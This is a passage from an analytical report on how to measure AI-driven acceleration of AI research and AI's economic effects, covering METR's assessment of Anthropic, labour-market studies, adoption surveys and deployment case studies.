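Because of this unevenness, the average success rate can rise when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task. If 39% of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be 46%, and if 60% were, it would be 57%. In OpenAI's September data, monitoring had grown notably since January, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from a change in what people delegate. But researchers were also handing over more ambitious tasks, which could make the trend understate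 the agents' improvement.

Taken at face value, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of roughly three hours. In METR's tests, the best models have a horizon of about a working week, over ten times as long. This fits Naam's argument that benchmarks imply much longer horizons than real research tasks do.

It doesn't show that the gap is growing, though. On the logistic curve from the section on automatic scoring, with a slope of 0.6, going from 23% to 46% is worth

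$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.23}{0.77}}{0.6} \approx 1.75 \text{ doublings}$$

in seven months, or one every four months. METR's recent figure is one every 3.6 months. With slopes between 0.4 and 1, the answer ranges from 2.7 to 6.7 months, so this is a rough check and two data points can't settle much. But it looks more like a delay of a little over a year than like a gap that widens with every model.

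### Work led by AI

With its 26% figure, Anthropic tried to measure responsibility for whole pieces of research. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), in which Anthropic had its own models rate how far Claude led each piece of work. People still supervised the work rated as led by Claude. The figure was under 1% in February.

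A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is startling, even if the raters were fairly generous. Its meaning for the pace of research is less clear. If the 26% took no human time at all and the other 74% went on as before, Amdahl's law would make the company

$$\frac{1}{0.74} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Supervision takes time, which lowers the figure. Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead, which raises it, possibly by a lot. And the raters were versions of the system they were rating, so a check by people on a sample of the same work would make the number much more useful.

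### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an outside organisation whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

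The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the index over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, the ratio is 1.9.

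| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The earlier rate is Anthropic's own rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report another METR comparison, in which the company's benchmark results improved about as much in the last twelve months as in the previous two years.

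Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included more unreleased internal models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) A sceptic looking only at public models could see one jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in the trend.

The drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is probably the most important reason for caution. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look better. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing developers understates its progress. The doubling would be partly an illusion under the first explanation but mostly real under the second.

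Lewis's objection to inferring acceleration from an index applies here too, because a ratio of slopes depends on how the index spaces its points. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the top of the scale harder to measure. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR says the link to wider, messier work is uncertain.

#### How much of it is due to AI

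METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 of the old rate and everything else adds 0.2. With the same share, AI would add 0.24 of the old rate if progress is actually 1.3 times as fast, and 1.6 times the old rate if it is 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Hiring, better management or a run of good ideas could still explain it, and the timing suggests that factors like these mattered at first. The index starts rising faster around October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work as late as February. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the early part of the acceleration. Its 80% figure is about why progress is still fast now, and the reasons for that judgment are redacted.

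Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. The estimates of algorithmic progress might answer Lewis's objection, since how much less computing power a given result now needs doesn't depend on the spacing of an index. Readers can't check the removed evidence, so they have to trust METR's account of it. METR itself was uncertain. Chan and Huamani report disagreements within its team, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

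Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Forecasters should therefore bear in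 mind that "less than two" can describe a figure very close to that threshold.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, discusses most of these limitations and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, because even a 1.3-times speedup would be a real effect on the output of a whole organisation, and none of the trials or benchmarks measured output at that scale.

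### How 45 times the code can mean twice the progress

A lab can write far more code yet improve its models only somewhat faster, because there are several other stages between writing code and producing a better model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards through these stages from METR's twofold estimate. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

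Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Say that better methods supplied a share $s$ of the earlier progress and now arrive $a$ times as fast, while training compute grows as before. Overall progress is then

$$s \times a + (1 - s)$$

times as fast. For this to equal 2, $a$ has to be 3 if $s$ is a half, or 2.5 if $s$ is two-thirds. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

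Finding better methods also takes two ingredients, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

$$a = \sqrt{L}$$

Making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so that multiple has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI.

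The same equations can be run forwards from the amount of code. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else (choosing ideas, reading results, persuading colleagues), and the everything else doesn't change. If coding has weight $w$, then $k$ times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by $k^w$. With $s$ at a half, Anthropic's two figures for code give these results:

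| Code per engineer | Weight of coding | Researcher's output | Pace of better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | One-third | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 times | One-half | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 45 times | One-third | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 45 times | One-half | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |

So an eightfold rise in code might speed up progress by only a fifth. The table's figures are too high because they count every extra line as being as useful as the old ones. But agents now also monitor training runs and answer technical questions, and leaving out this work makes the figures too low. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because fewer people were coming.

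Researchers at METR disagree about the first step of this calculation. Kwa (2026) argued in July that an eightfold rise in code implies a more than twofold uplift for each researcher in every standard economic model, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR dispute Kwa's assumptions or conclusion. Equal quality is a strong assumption, given what maintainers found when they read code that had passed its tests.

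The square root in Cotra's equation is even less certain. If experiments are the main constraint, extra labour adds much less than the equation implies. OpenAI warns that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but the supporting analysis is redacted.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, close to the calculated ten. This is weak support, because either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, so they could easily agree by chance, and because the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. In a May review, METR (2026) also rejected an earlier Anthropic staff survey as evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

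### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind looked for the same acceleration in its own records and didn't find it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

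Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true. If good ideas get harder to find, a lab needs an increasing amount of effective labour to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be supplying it. The index would then show no acceleration even though progress would have slowed without AI. Alternatively, something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking up the lab's progress.

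Anthropic measured roughly a doubling, while DeepMind found no significant change, even though both labs have skilled staff, early access and AI that writes most of their code. Google might be using agents less intensively, or Anthropic's index might overstate the increase. Finding out would require comparing both labs on the same index, but their internal indices use different sets of tests.

### Research judgment

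If coding takes almost no time, choosing what to work on will take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research more. Agents do little of this choosing so far. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output in August.

That may reflect researchers' preferences more than what the models can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude picked the next step at difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

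Two tests from later in 2026 point in opposite directions. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If experiments are the bottleneck, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would help as much as having 2.3 times the computing power for them.

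*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

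The difference is most likely due to feedback. In TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next, and the quality of its final answer can be measured. In TASTE, it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, and its judgement is scored against expert opinion. Experts disagree in nearly a quarter of cases, so some choices marked as mistakes may turn out to be good ones. But METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful to its researchers, which suggests that models really are weaker at judging untested ideas. An AI that is excellent at running a research programme but poor at choosing one could greatly speed up a lab while people still set the lab's direction.

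### Better measures of automated research

OpenAI's November report groups its evidence into inputs (how much researchers use agents), process (how the work gets done) and outputs (code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capability index). METR (2026) reviewed similar evidence in July and found each kind hard to convert into a figure for acceleration. For example, there is no record of the failed attempts behind famous cases where AI improved on the best human solution to an optimisation problem, or of how much human effort would have achieved the same result. A faster rise in capabilities is closer to what matters, but researchers would still have to work out how much of it AI caused.

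A few changes would make the labs' figures much easier to use. OpenAI could report success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, so that delegating easier tasks couldn't raise them. Other labs could publish comparable numbers by using OpenAI's six phases, which it took from Epoch AI. Labs could also publish the date each model became available to most of their staff, since METR used those dates to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Google's count of changes that needed a person is more informative than a share of code, because it measures some of the human effort that remains.

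OpenAI says it wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The natural measures to require would be those METR found most informative at Anthropic, but companies have the most reason to keep these from their competitors.

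## Surveys, payroll data and case reports from other employers

Few employers have an AI lab's expertise or computing budget. Some of the best evidence on ordinary workplaces comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched workers' survey answers about AI with official records of their pay and hours.

### Danish workers up to the end of 2024

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023, and a similar number a year later. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots should help, including accounting, teaching, customer support and software development. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a standard 37-hour week. Randomised trials in some of the same occupations had often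 found productivity gains above 15%.

To look for effects on pay, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

$$\text{effect} = \text{change in users' pay} - \text{change in non-users' pay}$$

If users' pay rose by 6% and non-users' by 5.9%, the estimated effect would be 0.1%. The method compares changes in pay, so it doesn't matter if users earned more to begin with. Up to June 2024, the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects above 1%. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the records to December 2024 and again found no effect, ruling out anything above 2%. Even daily chatbot users earned no more than they otherwise would have.

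This is now a historical result about chatbots. Agents that could finish long tasks alone barely existed in 2024. At METR's long-run rate, time horizons would have grown about 13-fold since the records ended.

Even for 2024, the study provides much stronger evidence about pay than about output. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of productivity gains reached workers' earnings. If 5% did, a 2.8% productivity gain would raise pay by 0.14%, far too little for the study to detect. Recorded hours wouldn't necessarily fall either, since 85% of users spent at least some of the saved time on other work tasks. The researchers had company revenue data only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether workplaces were producing more.

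The tasks themselves did change. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, rising to about 17% where employers actively promoted them. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Benchmarks mostly leave out both kinds of work, which together made up about three-fifths of the new tasks. Chatbots also created new work for a tenth of teachers who had never used one, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use.

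Time savings also differed widely between employers. Where an employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Where the employer did none of this, 7% used one daily. Employers didn't adopt these policies at random, but the pattern held when Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers with similar tasks at similar firms.

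### Young workers in exposed occupations

American payroll data seem to show a larger effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to estimate that generative AI had cut the relative employment of 22-to-25-year-olds by 16% in the most exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes. But the Danish decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which is hard to explain if employers were replacing junior staff with AI they had adopted.

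An occupation counts as exposed if AI could help with its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it, so a software hiring slump with unrelated causes could look like an effect of AI. The Danish comparison misses any effect that all workplaces share. For example, if clients start writing their own marketing copy with ChatGPT, agencies may hire fewer juniors whether or not the agencies use AI themselves.

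Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, also compared occupations by exposure and found that earnings rose in highly exposed ones. Workers may have received raises, but a loss of junior jobs can also increase average earnings. If nine people in an occupation earn $80,000 and one junior earns $40,000, the average is $76,000. If the junior leaves, the average rises by about 5% although nobody gets a raise.

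### How many firms use AI

Published estimates of adoption range from about a fifth of firms to nearly nine-tenths. The longest-running official American series comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the survey's results, with adoption rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, adds a version of the series weighted by employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figure with those from two other surveys. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains what two widely quoted commercial figures measure.

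| Source of the data | Share using AI | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% (18% unweighted) | November 2025–January 2026 | The same, but larger firms count for more |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | November 2025 | People who use generative AI for work |
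| Ramp, a corporate-card company | 55.9% | September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month |
| Atlanta Fed | 78% | November 2025 | US firms, weighted by number of employees |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

Much of the spread in AI adoption figures comes from weighting, as Brown (2026) points out in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*. If a town has one company of 900 people that uses AI and nine companies of ten people that don't, only 10% of the companies use AI, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does.

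Results also depend on which firms are sampled. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only firms in Ramp's transaction data, which probably adopt new software faster than most.

The Census series is the best of these for following a trend, as long as the question stays the same. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the question has changed twice. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Under that wording, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30%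 in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was previously called AI.

Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. TechInformed, reporting on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, says that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. But adoption can be limited to a few parts of a business. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions.

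### How many firms notice a difference

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. The surveys ran from November 2025 to January 2026, mostly through central banks. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

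That 89% includes firms that don't use AI at all. If every firm that noticed an effect was a user, about one user in six noticed something:

$$\frac{100 - 89}{69} \approx 16\%$$

These answers are also impressions, and a survey can't measure what sales would have been without AI. If a firm's sales rise or fall by 10% in a normal year, its chief executive could easily miss a 1% gain, so "no effect" is best read as "no effect large enough for the chief executive to see". The executives themselves used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average.

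They expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up 1.4% and employment down 0.7%. American executives expected productivity to rise 2.25%. These forecasts predate most of 2026's improvements in agents, so the same people might give higher figures now.

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports the answers:

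| | Employment rose | Employment fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023–February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025–February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

The 95.7% includes firms that weren't using AI, and only about 18% were using it in the second period. If only firms using AI reported a change, about a quarter of them did, split almost evenly between gains and losses. The first row casts doubt on this calculation, because about 5% of firms were using AI then, yet 5.4% reported that it had changed their employment. Some of these answers must be errors or come from AI users that the narrower question about AI use didn't capture.

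*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts. Once the researchers accounted for breadth of use and investment, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts. These correlations can't establish cause, but they fit the theory that AI changes staffing mainly when firms reorganise work around it.

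National productivity statistics can't yet show how far gains in AI capability carry over into deployment. They divide output by hours worked and don't record who used AI. If firms with 32% of employment had each become 3% more productive, the national figure would have risen by about 1%, and American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

### What technical workers say about themselves

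Individuals report much bigger gains than executives do. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Across three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what they could have produced without AI. The median reported speedup was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

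The size of these figures is doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic. Answers to two of the three value questions should also have agreed with each other. Someone who would need two months without AI to do last month's work should also say that, without AI, they would have produced half the value. The medians didn't agree, which suggests that people were guessing.

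METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in its first trial had misjudged their speed.

These workers' answers could be accurate and still be compatible with what executives report. Suppose a company has 200 people whose work is equally valuable, ten of them engineers, and AI then doubles the value of what each engineer produces. The company gains 5%. If the true gain per engineer is 20%, the company gains 1%, which its chief executive probably won't notice.

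### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The often-repeated claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. They reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, all in the first half of 2025.

Their figures follow organisations from first interest to successful use:

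| Type of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Succeeded | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General-purpose chatbot | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, most of which never piloted a task-specific tool. The last column divides the number of organisations that succeeded by the number that ran a pilot, a step that is missing from the popular version of the claim. This gives a failure rate of 75% for task-specific tools and 20% for general-purpose ones.

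A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A useful tool that nobody had evaluated would therefore count as a failure, while an executive's optimistic remark could be enough for a tool to count as a success. Challapally and colleagues described the figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews, not company reporting.

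The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it is about three of them, and the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, which the report recommends as a remedy.

The evidence supports only a more modest finding, that by mid-2025 few of these organisations could identify a clear financial return from custom AI tools. The executives' answers a few months later suggest much the same. Neither gives a failure rate for pilots, and the figure does not cover the agents that companies can buy at the end of 2026.

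### Which step sets the pace

Surveys average over very different kinds of work. In the four cases below, AI does well at the technical task, but another step determines how soon anyone benefits.

#### Hurricane forecasts: checking

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that, on average, three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. The center now ranks the DeepMind model among its best tools.

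The pace of adoption here depends on how quickly forecasts can be checked, and checking is quick. A five-day forecast of a storm's path can be checked five days later, and a single season provides many forecasts to score. The center already compared several models before issuing each forecast, so it could add another without reorganising its work or giving up responsibility for the result.

People may now be the weaker part of the system. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the center's official forecasts. Forecasters hadn't yet captured all of the model's advantage, though they may have good reasons to be cautious about a new model. A better forecast also doesn't guarantee an earlier evacuation, which depends on local officials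 and residents.

#### Formal mathematics: deciding what deserves attention

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. Checking a result this hard by hand could have taken specialists months.

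A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. Specialists also have to understand the argument before they can build on it. Most papers don't include a machine-checked proof, so moderators and referees have to decide which ones to read closely.

Those people are short of time. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which arXiv published, reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October, but submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education. These figures cover mathematics, physics, computer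 science and other fields, and AI may not explain all of the growth. In mathematics, at least, the slow step used to be establishing that a proof is correct, and now it is deciding whether the proof matters.

#### Rentosertib: clinical trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it acts on and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. The result was promising, but the trial was too small and too short to establish that the drug works.

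Insilico announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually want before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Here too, checking the results determines how long the work takes. Researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients' lungs, and a better model can't make the disease progress faster.

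Insilico has said it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. If this would otherwise have taken four years, and trials and approval take eight, AI would have cut the total from 12 years to nine and a half, making the process about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail in trials, but it will take many more trials to find out whether it does.

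#### Radiology: approval, and the rest of the job

Researchers have reported AI systems that match or beat radiologists on particular scans since at least 2017, but demand for radiologists has still grown. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

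One reason is that reading scans is only part of the work. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. By Amdahl's law, a perfect and instant image reader would make such a radiologist at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.36} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast. In practice the gain is smaller, because regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for systems that work without a radiologist. The radiologist has to look at the scan as well. Approval is therefore the step that sets the pace for reading scans, while the other 64% of the job limits how much approval could achieve. Cheaper scans might also lead doctors to order more of them, which would keep radiologists busy.

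AI already saves a good deal of work where a health service can change its routine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. In a randomised trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide which scans needed only one reader. Screening with AI took 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers as standard double reading.

Despite regulation, American health care and social assistance businesses were slightly more likely to use AI than businesses overall in early October 2026 (27.6% versus 24.6%), according to Kent Applied. Much of that use may be in paperwork, which doesn't need a regulator's permission.

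### Are these cases typical?

The four cases illustrate different bottlenecks, so they can't show how common each one is. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) analysed a larger set of what they call deployment cases, 28 in all, from education, health care, software engineering and law. They concluded that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring".

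The collection can't show how often benchmark gains fail to carry over into use, because every entry in its table is a case that succeeded on a benchmark and failed in use. A success in use, such as hurricane forecasting, could not have been included. The table would list the same 28 failures whether there had been 30 deployments or 30,000. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they searched for cases, and their count varies between 28, 25 and 24.

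Many of the cases also have little to do with current AI. Nearly half concern older systems, such as a recidivism score, hospital alarms and software that grades essays. One is an argument, based on research into memory, that AI-written summaries "plausibly" make students remember less, and it involves no deployment. Another, in which about 40% of a coding assistant's programs had security flaws, concerns a tool several generations old.

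The collection is more useful as a list of ways to be misled. In one case, a hospital algorithm predicted patients' costs well, but its users treated cost as a measure of medical need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, because less money had been spent on their care. Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have helped. In the four cases above, by contrast, the AI did the right task, but another step held up the work.

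Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, chose their material more systematically, though they studied tests and not deployments. They searched for papers on benchmarks for AI agents and used a language model to assess about 1,300 of them. A benchmark suitable for a public agency, they argue, should:

- break a process into tasks that depend on one another
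- use realistic tasks from the public sector
- report what the agent costs to run
- report whether it treats different groups fairly

None of the benchmarks met every criterion. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and a single paper reported both. The language model's labels often differed from those of human experts on whether a benchmark covered a whole process. In most of these cases the model had counted the benchmark as covering one and the experts had not, so stricter labelling would be unlikely to find many suitable benchmarks.

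An agency that decides who receives benefits therefore has little published evidence to use. It has to follow the law, document its reasons and let people appeal, and a test of whether an agent reached the right answer doesn't measure any of that. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and a similar failure in Michigan's unemployment system, which critics have blamed on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

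The National Hurricane Center, also a public agency, didn't need an outside benchmark because every season it scores the same forecasts its staff use against the storms it tracked. A benefits office could similarly run an agent on past cases and compare its decisions with those that survived appeal. This would take longer, and it would miss people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

To find out which of these agencies is more typical, researchers would need to choose deployments before knowing how they turned out. The Census panel would be a good place to start because it already identifies firms that plan to adopt AI in the next six months. Researchers could follow a random sample of those firms and record which step held up each project, including projects nobody would otherwise write about.

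## Which metrics have forecast economic effects and research automation

Following a sample of firms from plan to result would take years. Governments, investors and AI companies have to make forecasts sooner, using existing measures. A good measure changes before the outcome does and tracks it closely. It should also keep distinguishing better models from worse ones as models improve, be hard to game, and be available soon enough to use.

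| Measure | Moves before the outcome? | Tracks the outcome? | Still separates new models? | Hard to game? | Available within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark score | Yes | Weakly | Rarely for long | No | Days |
| Composite capability index | Yes | Ranks models well; size of gaps is doubtful | Yes, while harder benchmarks keep arriving | Partly | Weeks |
| Time horizon | Yes | Fairly well for self-contained software work | Only while METR can add longer tasks | Partly | Weeks |
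| Acceptance rate on whole projects | Yes | Better, for work with a clear brief | Yes, for now | Partly; depends on the graders | Weeks |
| Randomised trial of uplift | Slightly | Well, for the people and tasks in the trial | Yes, if it compares models | Mostly | Six months or more |
| Workers' estimates of their own speed-up | Slightly | Poorly | Yes, there is no ceiling | No | Days |
| Pace of progress inside a lab | Yes, for the economy | Closely, for research automation | Depends on the index behind it | No; the lab controls the data | Months |
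| AI companies' revenue | Yes, for productivity | Tracks spending closely and value roughly | Yes, there is no ceiling | Mostly | Months |
| Adoption surveys | Slightly | Track use, not benefit | No | Mostly | Weeks |
| Productivity and pay statistics | No | They are the outcome | No | Yes | Months or years |

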